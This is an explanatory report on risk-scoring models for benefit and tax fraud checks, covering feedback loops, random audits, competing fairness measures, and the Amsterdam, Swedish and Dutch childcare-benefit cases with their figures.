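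Ensign and colleagues achieved the same effect by discarding some of the crimes found. If the officer goes to one area 90% of the time, their method discards 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in the other area. In their simulations, this brought the split of visits close to the true crime rates. The method requires changing only the data that goes into the prediction software.

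The method can't account for claims that had no chance of selection, because they are never checked and so produce no finds to scale up. Its estimates are also unreliable when the chance of selection is small. In the 2% example, the agency finds 140 of the 200 irregular claims by checking those it flagged, and misses 60 among the other 9,000 claims. If it checks 90 of those 9,000 at random, each has a 1% chance of selection, so every find counts as 100. It will usually find none or one, which gives an estimate of 140 or 240 irregular claims when the true number is 200. If it checks 900 instead, each find counts as 10, and the estimate will usually be within about 45 of the true number.

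Revelas and colleagues proved that an insurer can update a model without weighting if it selects claims using only recorded past results and the model has the right form. Weighting matters more when developers count the frauds found or want an estimate for all claims. Tips are harder to deal with because nobody knows how likely a person was to be reported.

### Planning which low scores to check

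A third approach is to select claims partly at random. Revelas and colleagues suggest drawing each claim with a probability proportional to its predicted chance of fraud, so that a claim scored at 30% is ten times as likely to be drawn as one scored at 3%. Every claim then has some chance of being checked, but none is certain to be.

Selecting claims in proportion to risk can greatly reduce the number of irregular claims found when fraud is rare, because the many low-scoring claims take up a large share of the checks. In the 2% example, the top 1,000 claims each have a 14% chance of being irregular, and the other 9,000 have a chance of under 1%. Selection in proportion to risk would send about 300 of the 1,000 checks to the lower group. The hit rate would fall from 14% to about 10%, a loss of 40 finds, compared with 12 for a 10% random sample. The agency would get more information about low-scoring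 claims, but it might prefer to check fewer of them.

Henderson and colleagues compared several such methods on IRS data from 2006 to 2014. They treated the random audits, more than 10,000 returns a year, as the whole population and let each method choose 600 a year. Each method got its results a year late, as the IRS would. They measured how much unpaid tax each method found, how far its estimate of the average error was from the true average, and how many of its audits changed the tax by less than $200.

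| Method | Tax found | Average error of the estimate | Audits with almost no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 36.5% |
| The same, with a 10% random sample | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 38.3% |
| Chance weighted by predicted amount | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 53.1% |

The first three methods found similar amounts, with differences within the range of chance. Some random selection therefore reduced the amount found only slightly, and it made the estimate of overall error much better. The third method, which groups returns by predicted amount and then draws from the groups at random, gave an estimate that was almost exactly right on average. But its estimates had a standard deviation of 31% across runs, so any single one could easily be off by a third. A setting with a lower standard deviation, 24.5%,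 found $40.5 million.

Always choosing the highest predicted amounts worked surprisingly well, given that this method should suffer most from the loop. Henderson and colleagues think the predictions were imprecise enough to spread the audits over many kinds of return. They warn that this may not hold with a larger population. Unlike benefits, tax also has a few returns with very large amounts, so a benefit agency should repeat the comparison on its own random checks before relying on these figures.

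More recent theory also considers how people respond to checks. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models people who can improve or fake some of the information they provide, and an organisation that learns the truth only about those it audits. The paper proves how much the organisation loses while it learns where to audit, and why it should tune the amount of auditing instead of auditing as much as possible. These results haven't been tested on benefit claims, but they suggest that an agency that publishes its criteria should expect the base rate to change.

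### Checks an auditor can run

1. Ask why staff checked each case in the training data: the score, a tip, a random draw or a watch list. Then calculate what share of each new version's cases came from the model's own flags. If the agency didn't record the reasons, it can't rule out a loop.
2. For each year, compare a group's share of the checks with its finds per check in the random sample. If the share keeps rising and the rate does not, a runaway loop is the likely explanation.
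3. Retrain the model without the cases that its own flags produced, and see how many of the top 1,000 claims change. If many do, use random checks to find out which ranking is better.
4. Count last year's checks in each tenth of the ranking. Where there were none, the agency has no current evidence that the scores are right, and it should draw some claims at random.
5. List the inputs that the agency's own actions can change, such as debts, earlier corrections and caseworkers' notes. Rescore a sample of people using the values from before their first check. A large fall in their scores suggests the kind of loop that Laufer describes.
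6. Run the full procedure, including retraining, on invented claims with the same base rate in two groups. Start once with 60% of the checks on the first group and once with 40%. If the two runs don't end up close together, the procedure preserves whatever imbalance it starts with. This test needs no personal data, so an agency can do it before the model scores a single claimant.

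## Comparing who bears the wrong flags

An agency's overall base rate and hit rate don't show whose claims it wrongly flags. To find out, the agency fills in a separate confusion matrix for each group, such as men and women, and compares them. The result can depend on which figures it compares, so both sides in a dispute about bias may have correct numbers.

Amsterdam wanted its first model to pick out welfare applications that an investigator should look at. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

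### Five measures

In the formulas below, TP stands for right flags, FP for wrong flags, TN for correct applications that were not flagged, and "all" for everyone in the group.

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / all | 34.58% | 53.04% | None |
| Wrong flags as a share of the group | FP / all | 13.70% | 17.68% | Flagged claims |
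| Share of flags that are wrong | FP / (TP + FP) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Flagged claims |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Flagged and unflagged claims |

The model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. Among applicants with nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged. But the model's flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong than its flags on non-Dutch applicants.

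Applicants and caseworkers need different measures. An applicant who has filled in everything correctly wants to know her chance of being investigated, which is the false positive rate. A caseworker with a flagged file wants to know how far to trust the flag, which depends on the share of flags that are wrong. Agencies tend to prefer the second measure, partly because they can calculate it from their own investigations.

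The fifth measure compares flags with how common irregularities really are. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, proposed it for deciding who gets a scarce resource, such as medical care. Applied to investigations, it is called equal burden:

group's share of flagged claims = group's share of irregular claims

If women account for 56% of the irregular claims in a random sample, they should account for 56% of the flags. This means the flag rate divided by the base rate of irregular claims should be the same for every group.

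### Why the measures conflict

The base rates can also be calculated from the table. Dividing wrong flags as a share of the group by the false positive rate gives the share of applications that were correct. For Dutch applicants that is 13.70 / 25.86, or 53%, so about 47% needed investigation. For non-Dutch applicants it is 17.68 / 43.88, or 40%, so about 60% needed investigation.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
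|---|---|---|
| Needed investigation | 470 | 597 |
| Of these, flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Did not need investigation | 530 | 403 |
| Of these, flagged | 137 | 177 |

The non-Dutch group had 40 more wrong flags and fewer people with correct applications, so its false positive rate was much higher. It also had 145 more right flags, so a smaller share of its flags was wrong.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that connects these figures. With p for the base rate, h for the hit rate and s for the share of irregular claims that the model flags:

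false positive rate = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − h) / h) × s

If two groups have the same h and s but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In Amsterdam, p / (1 − p) was 0.89 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants, so with equal h and s the non-Dutch false positive rate would have been 1.67 times the Dutch rate. The actual ratio was 1.70. The model's flags were more reliable for non-Dutch applicants, which lowered their false positive rate, but the model also caught more of their irregular applications (59% against 44%), which raised the rate by about as much.

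Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The score's developer answered that a high-risk rating was right equally often for both groups. Both statements were true. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended.

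Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a cut-off. Suppose a score is calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have an irregular claim whichever group they belong to. The scores in a group then add up to its number of irregular claims. If y is the average score of people with irregular claims and x that of people with correct ones:

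p = y × p + x × (1 − p), which gives x = (1 − y) × p / (1 − p)

If people with irregular claims have an average score of 0.7 in both groups, people with correct claims must average 0.27 at Amsterdam's Dutch base rate and 0.44 at the non-Dutch one. Both averages can match across the groups only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect (y = 1 and x = 0). No algorithm can avoid this constraint, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it also applies to human decision-makers.

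People sometimes read too much into the theorem. Petersen and colleagues note that flags based on a calibrated score can still have equal error rates, because calibration describes the scores while error rates describe the yes-or-no decisions. But if the error rates are equal and the base rates differ, the hit rates will differ.

Reducing bias on one measure does not always increase it on another, contrary to Lighthouse Reports' comparison of the problem to whack-a-mole. If Amsterdam had flagged fewer non-Dutch applicants, it would have narrowed the gaps in the share flagged, the false positive rate and wrong flags as a share of the group, though the gap in the share of flags that are wrong would probably have grown. A model with better information can also make fewer mistakes in both groups, which leaves less room for gaps of any kind.

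### How Amsterdam built its model

Amsterdam began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated. Until 2007 it visited every applicant at home. By the time of the project, caseworkers chose whom to investigate, and more than half of those investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article. The city projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

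The developers used an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, so staff can see how much an applicant's assets, for example, added to the score. The model had 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets, income and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

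A council of benefit recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. In March 2022 it still told the city to stop the project, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the case was "investigation-worthy". The city admitted that staff could interpret this term differently, so the labels could reflect caseworkers' biases.

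The same problem affects the base rates of 47% and 60%. They describe a set of applications with far more suspect cases than usual, not ordinary applicants, because caseworkers used to send only about 7% of cases to investigators. The 13-point gap between the groups could reflect a real difference in how often applications were wrong, or differences in whom caseworkers suspected.

### The measure the city chose

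Amsterdam decided to equalise the share of each group that is wrongly flagged. It reasoned that an investigation without cause does harm, so the harm should fall evenly across groups. It rejected another measure, the share of flags that are wrong, because it thought this focused on the model's efficiency instead of its effect on vulnerable people.

This is a defensible choice. It also let the city calculate the figure from the investigations it had done and the number of applicants in each group, without knowing how many unflagged applications were correct.

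The measure also has a weakness, because it divides wrong flags by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating. If 15% of each group had been wrongly flagged, the city would have met its target, yet a Dutch applicant with a correct application would have had a 28% chance of a flag (15 / 53) and a non-Dutch applicant with a correct application a 37% chance (15 / 40.3). The higher a group's base rate, the more the measure understates the risk to members with correct applications. A city that mainly wants to protect these people should look at the false positive rate, and pay for the random checks needed to measure it.

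### The first test and the reweighting

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then rechecked the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In the results, which came in May 2022, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, people with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

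The city also measured its caseworkers the same way, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers' bias was the opposite of the model's: they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Without this comparison, the city could have shown that the model was biased, but not whether it was worse than what it would replace.

The developers then reweighted the training data. They gave investigation-worthy cases more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if not, and did the reverse for the other cases. Suppose, for example, that 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants are labelled as worth investigating. A common method counts each labelled Western case as 1.25 cases and each labelled non-Western case as 0.83, so both groups end up with 50 out of 100. Training then no longer pushes the model to associate nationality, or anything that goes with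 it, with a higher risk.

Reweighting corrects the data if the original difference came from biased caseworkers. But if non-Western applicants really did make more mistakes, perhaps because the forms were harder for them, the model learns something untrue about both groups. The city couldn't tell which was the case from the labels alone, and it had no random sample to check them against.

Reweighting worked by the city's chosen measure, as Western and non-Western applicants were now wrongly flagged at almost the same rate. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between men and women remained. The gap between nationality groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, as expected, because flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable and the model now flagged only the stronger cases among people with a non-Western nationality. Lighthouse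 Reports also found that the disadvantage for full-time parents had grown, which the city had not tested for because its bias analysis did not include parenthood.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned about this kind of side effect. The algorithm could still be biased against migrant women, for example, even if the figures for migrants as a whole were equal, and correcting that bias could leave the same problem in a smaller group.

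### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city ran the reweighted model on all of the nearly 1,600 new applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, gives the pilot's dates as April to July instead.

The bias reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city also investigated more people than before, although the model was meant to reduce investigations. An investigation prompted by the model was about as likely to find something as one prompted by a caseworker, so the city also investigated more people whose applications were correct.

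Investigations probably rose because more than half the cases in the training data had the label, so a cut-off of 0.56 flagged too many ordinary applications. The city could have reduced the number of wrong flags by raising the cut-off, but that would not necessarily have closed the gaps between groups.

The reversal is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, if Western and non-Western applicants differed more in the training data than among new applicants. Applicants in the summer of 2023 may also have differed from those in 2021. The pilot's pattern matches the caseworkers' own, possibly because investigators decided which flags were wrong and some of their habits affected the result, but the match may be a coincidence.

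Chance may have played a part too. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, a difference of 2.2 points with a margin of error of about 3 points. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the difference would be 4.4 points, just outside the margin of about 4.1. A pilot of this size could detect a large bias but couldn't measure a moderate one precisely. An agency should work out how precisely a pilot can measure bias before it starts, because afterwards it will be tempted to treat every gap as either a finding or noise.

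### Why the city stopped

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that the pilot would end. He later told the council that it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

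The decision was reasonable because the model had missed both of its aims, and testing a third version would have meant investigating more real applicants. But the city went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, an objection raised by Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model. Nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias as the team had tried to correct the model's, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on the caseworkers' bias.

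The city's public register entry for the model, last changed in September 2025, lists it as out of use. But the entry still says that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics. That was the finding before the pilot, and someone who read only the register would not learn that the bias had come back.

The figures are totals, because data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports wrote the tests, and the city ran them. The totals cover eight groupings, including sex, age, nationality and parenthood, but they can't be combined to look at, for example, non-Dutch mothers. The city also couldn't reproduce the original split between its training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differ from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain. Lighthouse Reports found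 the results substantively the same and saw no sign that anyone had altered them.

### Sweden's random sample

In Sweden, the inspectorate ISF, which supervises the agency Försäkringskassan, studied the agency's model for temporary parental allowance and concluded in 2018 that it did not meet the standard for equal treatment. The agency rejected that conclusion and questioned the method. It also refused to release the data, but Lighthouse Reports got the same dataset from ISF. It covers 6,129 investigations from 2017, 5,082 selected by the model and 1,047 selected at random.

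About 978,000 people applied that year. Lighthouse Reports used the random sample to estimate how many belonged to each group and how many in each group had made a mistake, then compared the groups.

| Comparison | Chance of selection | False positive rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women against men | over 1.5 times | over 1.7 times | 0.93 times |
| Foreign background against Swedish | nearly 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times |
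| No degree against degree | over 3.3 times | over 3 times | 1.19 times |
| Income below median against above | 2.97 times | over 3 times | 1.09 times |

To check whether the differences were due to chance, the journalists redrew the data 10,000 times and counted how often a difference changed direction.

The model selected about 0.5% of applicants, or roughly 4 in 1,000 men and 6 in 1,000 women. Parents with correct applications were unlikely to be selected whatever their group, but some groups were overrepresented among those selected.

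The pattern for people with a foreign background, without a degree or on a low income resembles Amsterdam's. The model selected them far more often, but its flags on them were right more often. Someone judging the model by its hit rate could argue that it was too lenient towards them. Women fared worse than men on both measures, because the model selected them more often and its flags on them were right slightly less often.

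In the random sample, women did not make more mistakes than men, which largely rules out that they made enough extra mistakes to match the extra flags. The sample included 587 women (about 56%) and 460 men. If a fifth of applications contained a mistake, as in the agency's random checks for 2021, the margin of error on the difference between the sexes would be about 5 percentage points. For mistakes to be 1.5 times as common among women, the rates would have to be something like 23.4% and 15.6%, a gap of nearly 8 points, which a sample this size would probably have shown.

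The other groups are less clear-cut. On the equal burden measure, all of them were flagged more than their share of mistakes in the random sample would justify, but some probably did make more mistakes. The ratios for low earners imply this. Low earners were selected 2.97 times as often and had a higher hit rate, so their false positive rate could be over three times as high only if a smaller share of them had correct applications. For these groups, the relevant figure is therefore the excess of flags over mistakes, which is smaller than the selection ratio.

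The data are from 2017. The agency refused to provide later years and has since withdrawn the model. The dataset came in separate versions for sex, income, education and background that cannot be linked, so nobody outside the agency can tell how often the model selected women with a foreign background.

### A fairness procedure that the model passed

After the inspectorate's criticism, Försäkringskassan wrote its own procedure for testing equal treatment, which Lighthouse Reports obtained under freedom of information law:

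1. Staff compare each group's share of the random sample with its share of the cases the model selected. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. If it passes, the test ends there.
2. For a group that fails, staff compare its share of the selected cases with its share of the selected cases that really contained a mistake. A difference of more than 10 points is a failure.
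3. If the group fails again, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the first two steps. Only people with a university degree failed the first step, because their share had halved. Every group passed the second. The agency could have used the model without changing anything.

The limits in the first step are very wide. Men were 44% of the random sample, so they would fail the test only if their share of selected cases fell to 22%. The model could select almost 3.5 times as many women as men, making a woman almost 2.8 times as likely to be selected as a man, and still pass. The rule can also give different results for two groups in the same comparison. A group that makes up more than half of applicants can't double its share, so the test can detect overselection of women only through the drop in men's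 share. Similarly, a large group without degrees can pass while the smaller group with degrees fails.

The second step is hardly stricter. Women made up about 66% of the cases the model selected. Their share of real mistakes would be 10 points lower only if men's hit rate were about 1.5 times women's, for example 45% against 30%. Small groups are even less protected. If a group makes up 8% of the selected cases, its share can drop by at most 8 points, so it would pass even if every flag on it were wrong.

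Lighthouse Reports also objects that any group passing the first step never reaches the second, so a model that selects groups equally often could be much less reliable for one of them without anyone noticing. It adds that the procedure tests one characteristic at a time and doesn't compare groups with each other, which is the usual way to measure bias. The agency confirmed that it uses the procedure but would not say how often or with what results. It did not dispute the journalists' analysis but argued that unequal selection is no disadvantage because a human makes the final decision.

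A better version would publish the ratios between groups in selection rate and hit rate, with margins of error, and compare both with the random sample. The agency already had the data for this.

### When unequal flags reflect unequal error rates

The strongest defence of a model that flags some groups more often than others is that some groups do make more mistakes. If claimants whose income changes every month make twice as many errors as people on a fixed salary, a model that flagged both equally often would not be targeting the errors it is supposed to find. Riksrevisionen's *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026), a report by Sweden's national audit office, accepts that differences between groups can have objective causes. It concludes that agencies need to analyse those causes, which few do.

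A properly drawn and checked random sample can test this defence, but only if it has enough people in each group. In a group of about 105 people, a tenth of the Swedish sample, the margin of error on a mistake rate of 20% is about 8 percentage points, so only a very large difference would be detectable. Petersen and colleagues had this problem with data on 4,652 young offenders in Catalonia. They compared 41 overlapping groups, each with at least 100 people in the test data, and found it nearly impossible to say reliably whether the model was fair to them.

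Even with a good sample, one group may be flagged more often because its risk is concentrated in fewer people. Suppose two groups have 1,000 claimants each, and 75 irregular claims each. In group A, 100 people have a 30% risk and the other 900 have a 5% risk. In group B, everyone has a 7.5% risk. An agency that can check 100 people and ranks them by their true risk will pick all of them from A, although both groups have the same number of irregular claims. The score is accurate and the flags are as reliable as they can be, but equal burden fails completely. Petersen and colleagues describe this as a general conflict between predicting risk accurately and selecting groups in proportion.

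The same could have happened with Swedish women, if their mistakes were easier to predict than men's. Their slightly lower hit rate doesn't rule this out, since an agency that selects more people from one group will go further down that group's ranking. Alternatively, the model may have learned from past investigations to detect the kinds of mistake women make and missed men's. To distinguish these explanations, the agency could train a model only on randomly checked cases and see whether women still dominate the top of the ranking. With 1,047 cases the model would have to be simple, but the agency could combine random checks from several years.

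Hit rates can also point to bias without a random sample. Riksrevisionen cites a study of Swedish police work in which about 30% of drug cases against people whose mothers were born in Africa or Southwest Asia ended with a finding that no crime had taken place, compared with about 15% for people whose mothers were born in the Nordic countries. A higher share of wrong suspicions in one group suggests that officers needed less evidence to suspect its members. But equal hit rates don't rule out bias, because investigators may find fault more readily with one group. A random sample has the same weakness if the same investigators check it. Having a second caseworker judge the files with names and nationalities removed would help show whether this is happening.

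Agencies often say that data protection law prevents them from making such comparisons. Riksrevisionen found that most of the seven Swedish agencies it examined, which included Försäkringskassan, had not investigated whether there was a lawful way to do it. It notes that a person's nationality or country of birth doesn't always count as sensitive data, although the rules differ between agencies. It also advises against comparing only people born in Sweden with people born abroad. Officials may regard people from different regions very differently, so a model could be biased against applicants from one region while the average for everyone born abroad looks normal.

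## What caseworkers did with flagged files in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Försäkringskassan defended its unequal flags by saying that a human makes the final decision. Staff also made the final decisions at the Dutch benefits agency, where from 2013 to 2019 a model only picked childcare and housing benefit claims for review. Even so, people whose claims the model picked could lose a year's childcare benefit over a missing document, and the government later recognised thousands of them as victims of the childcare benefits scandal.

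The scandal mostly affected low-income families and led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021. The model was only one of the ways parents came under suspicion. Staff also followed up signals of organised fraud and reviewed some claims because the amounts were high.

### Who ended up with a caseworker

The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using the model's nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the finance minister in 2021, according to a letter to parliament by the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022). Dienst Toeslagen's privacy assessment shows that the age of the citizen number was included to establish how long someone had been in the country. The agency has since accepted that this indicator also had a discriminatory effect.

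An annex to the 2022 letter, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, compares the people whose claims staff reviewed with everyone who received the benefit, using one model run per year from 2015 to 2019.

| | Childcare, selected | Childcare, all | Housing, selected | Housing, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% | 31% | 7% |
| Median age of citizen number | 2 years | 28 years | 2 years | 22 years |
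| Average yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 | €8,971 | €16,036 |

The incomes are the applicant's own for childcare benefit and the household's for housing benefit.

Based on the first row, the model selected people without Dutch nationality about 6.4 times as often as Dutch nationals for childcare benefit (21/79 divided by 4/96), and about 6 times as often for housing benefit. Part of the gap may come from income, because poorer households get larger benefits and can therefore run up larger repayments. Other indicators had no obvious link to background. For example, 42% of the selected housing claims gave a rent divisible by ten, against 6% of all claims. The agency probably treated a round figure as a sign that the tenant hadn't copied it from the contract.

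The government argued that nationality alone could never get a claim selected, and that someone who differed on one characteristic would probably still have been in the highest risk group, because the selected people stood out on many indicators at once. Group averages can't support the second claim, because a person just above the cut-off could have dropped below it if a single answer had changed. Rescoring the same people with only their nationality changed would settle the point, but the agency says it cannot reconstruct the selections. Lighthouse Reports ran this kind of test for sex and language in Rotterdam.

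### The rules that staff applied

A selected claim went to a team for intensive supervision. A caseworker checked it against the legal conditions and usually wrote to the applicant to ask for documents. If the applicant didn't reply in full, the law required a reminder with a new deadline, and the agency could stop the benefit only after that deadline. In some work processes, staff sent the reminder and stopped the benefit at the same time. The agency no longer does this.

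Reviewers knew that a claim had a high risk score but received no explanation, so they couldn't check whether the reason made sense, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*. Amnesty also says that the authorities had an incentive to recover as much money as possible, to prove that the system was efficient.

The strict rule on parents' own contributions, which staff applied until late 2019, could turn a small shortfall into a very large debt.

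Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000. The benefit covers €10,000, close to the average for the selected claims, and the parent should pay the other €2,000 but pays only €1,800. Under the strict rule she could have to repay the whole €10,000. If the agency had recalculated her benefit on the €11,800 she had actually spent, she would have owed about €167. A caseworker could therefore be right that something was wrong with the claim and still demand about sixty times that amount. Better predictions wouldn't have helped her, since the flag would have been correct.

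### What happened to 92,882 selected claims

The agency's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, published in January 2024, covers every selection from 2014 to 2019. The records for 2013 were incomplete.

| | Childcare benefit | Housing benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Selected claims | 26,054 | 66,828 |
| Stopped | 39% | 39% |
| Lowered | 24% | 29% |
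| Unchanged | 30% | 26% |
| Raised | 7% | 6% |
| Average amount before review | €9,971 | €2,099 |
| Average change | −€4,488 | −€896 |

Staff lowered or stopped about two thirds of the claims. Half of the childcare reviews cost the applicant €1,526 or less, while one in ten cost at least €14,269.

The agency puts the number of people selected at just over 80,000. That figure is the sum for the two benefits, so it may double-count people selected for both. The 2022 analysis gave about 79,000, of whom about 20,000 did not have Dutch nationality.

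About 5,500 of these people had been officially recognized as victims of the scandal by January 2024. They made up 22% of the people selected for a childcare benefit review (4,451 of 20,022) but under 2% of those selected for a housing benefit review. The housing figure is a poor measure of whether those reviews were fair, because recognition concerns what happened to someone's childcare benefit.

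### The label "intent or gross negligence"

After a review, the agency could label an applicant as having acted with "intent or gross negligence". It did so in 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare cases, or 12%, and in 612 of the 66,828 housing cases, or 1%. There were far fewer fines, 136 for childcare and 34 for housing.

The agency applied the label when it suspected that someone had deliberately given wrong information, but sometimes also when information was missing. In some periods, it automatically applied the label to anyone with a debt above a certain amount. The agency thinks this threshold may explain why childcare applicants got the label so much more often, since their claims were almost five times as large on average.

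People with the label could be refused a personal payment plan. In the example above, the parent who was €200 short could get a €10,000 demand, be labelled because the demand was so large, and then be refused when she asked to pay in instalments, all without anyone having to find that she meant to deceive.

We can't tell how many labels resulted from the model's selections. The count includes anyone who got the label after a review, and the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023) told parliament that it was unknown whether the reviews had caused the labels. An analyst who used the label as evidence of fraud would also be partly measuring the size of people's debts.

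### A study of 2,400 files

These totals don't show how staff reached their decisions, so Dienst Toeslagen asked employees to go through 2,400 files one by one and published the results in December 2024. The employees knew the rules and the computer systems but had never handled a claim selected by the model. They recorded each step, such as a letter, phone call or objection, but didn't judge whether it was right.

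Half of the files came from the model and half from other checks, with 600 childcare and 600 housing files in each half. Every set of 600 consisted of six groups of 100:

- claims that staff stopped
- claims that they lowered by at least the average percentage (45% for childcare, 42.5% for housing)
- claims that they lowered by less
- claims that they left unchanged
- claims that they raised
- claims from people later recognised as victims

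The childcare comparison files were claims that staff had reviewed because the amount was high. The housing comparison files came from people whom a caseworker had marked as risky after an earlier check. Staff had often just checked these people and already had their documents, so they sent only 12 letters for 600 files. This left the housing half of the study without a usable comparison group, although the agency argues that the childcare group could serve for both because the model's childcare and housing files looked alike.

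Two professors, one of social psychology and one of statistics, validated the study's design and results. They also chaired the working group's meetings and helped design the study, so they were closer to it than outside referees would be.

The childcare results for the model's files are below. Each row covers 100 files, except the total.

| Outcome | Letters asking for documents | No full reply | Reminders | Marked for manual review |
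|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 92 | 88 | 6 | 91 |
| Lowered by 45% or more | 83 | 30 | 18 | 49 |
| Lowered by less | 74 | 27 | 19 | 26 |
| Unchanged | 43 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Raised | 74 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| Recognised victims | 82 | 57 | 15 | 57 |
| Total | 448 | 221 | 71 | 233 |

If we weight each outcome by its share of all the childcare claims that the model selected, about 60% of letters got no full reply. The 49% in the bottom row is unweighted. Stopped claims are a sixth of the sample but 39% of the selected claims, while raised claims are also a sixth of the sample but only 7% of the selected claims. The same weighting implies that staff sent letters for 73% of the selected claims. The agency's full count gives 70%, so the sample seems to represent each outcome fairly.

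### Letters, reminders and objections

In almost nine in ten of the stopped claims, the parent hadn't fully answered a letter. Only 6 of those 88 parents got a reminder, even though the law required one. In the four groups where staff lowered the benefit, left it unchanged or raised it, 50 of the 76 parents who hadn't replied in full got a reminder.

Reminders may well have kept some parents from losing their benefit. But caseworkers may also have sent reminders mainly when a claim already looked sound, and some of the parents who lost their benefit may have moved away or known they weren't entitled to it. The study can't separate these explanations.

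Staff stopped most childcare claims without sending a separate reminder, though the agency's two sources give different rates. In the sample, about 86 of the 100 stopped claims had a letter and no reminder, compared with 6,699 of 10,181 (66%) in the full count. The rates differ possibly because the full count includes letters that both stopped the benefit and reminded the parent.

In 67 of the 600 childcare files, the applicant objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded. Among the stopped claims alone, 30 of 100 applicants did so and 21 succeeded, so the agency later changed its own decision, at least in part, on about one in five stopped claims. The true share of wrong stops is probably higher, because someone who hadn't managed to answer the first letter may not have managed an objection either. An objection took about four months on average, and a court appeal nearly ten.

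### The mark for manual review

After finishing a file, a caseworker could add a mark that sent every later application or change from the same person to manual review. This was partly to stop people from undoing the outcome by reporting their old details again. The mark worked much like the hand-kept watch list whose review outcomes went into the model's training data.

Staff added the mark to 233 of the 600 childcare files selected by the model and to 186 of the 600 comparison files. The gap is 8 percentage points with a margin of error of about 5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap also depends on the outcome. Among people whose benefit they had stopped, staff marked 91 of the 100 selected by the model and 51 of the 100 in the comparison group. Among people whose benefit they had left unchanged, they marked 3 selected by the model and 27 in the comparison group.

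The instructions were unclear about when to use the mark, so caseworkers decided for themselves. The pattern may have arisen because they took a stopped benefit as confirming the model's suspicion and an unchanged one as refuting it, but the study recorded no reasoning that would test this. They may also have trusted people with large benefits less, whatever the outcome.

The agency considers the practical effect small. When a marked person's next claim came up, staff asked for new evidence in only 7 of the 233 cases and in none of the 186. But the study didn't measure how long these people waited for a decision, or whether the mark discouraged them from reporting changes. The agency has since deleted all marks more than a year old and tightened the criteria for adding them.

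### Was the treatment harsher after selection by the model?

Dienst Toeslagen reported finding no indication that staff treated people selected by the model more harshly than people selected in other ways. Most of the evidence on childcare benefit is consistent with this. Parents selected by the model got a reminder more often when they hadn't replied in full (71 of 221, against 14 of 197). Across both benefits, 28 of the 1,200 files selected by the model led to an entry in the agency's fraud register within a year, against 34 of the 1,200 comparison files. Staff passed hardly any files in either group to a fraud team. Excluding the groups made up of recognised victims, parents selected by the model were later recognised as victims about as often as others (146 of 500 childcare files, against 145 of 500).

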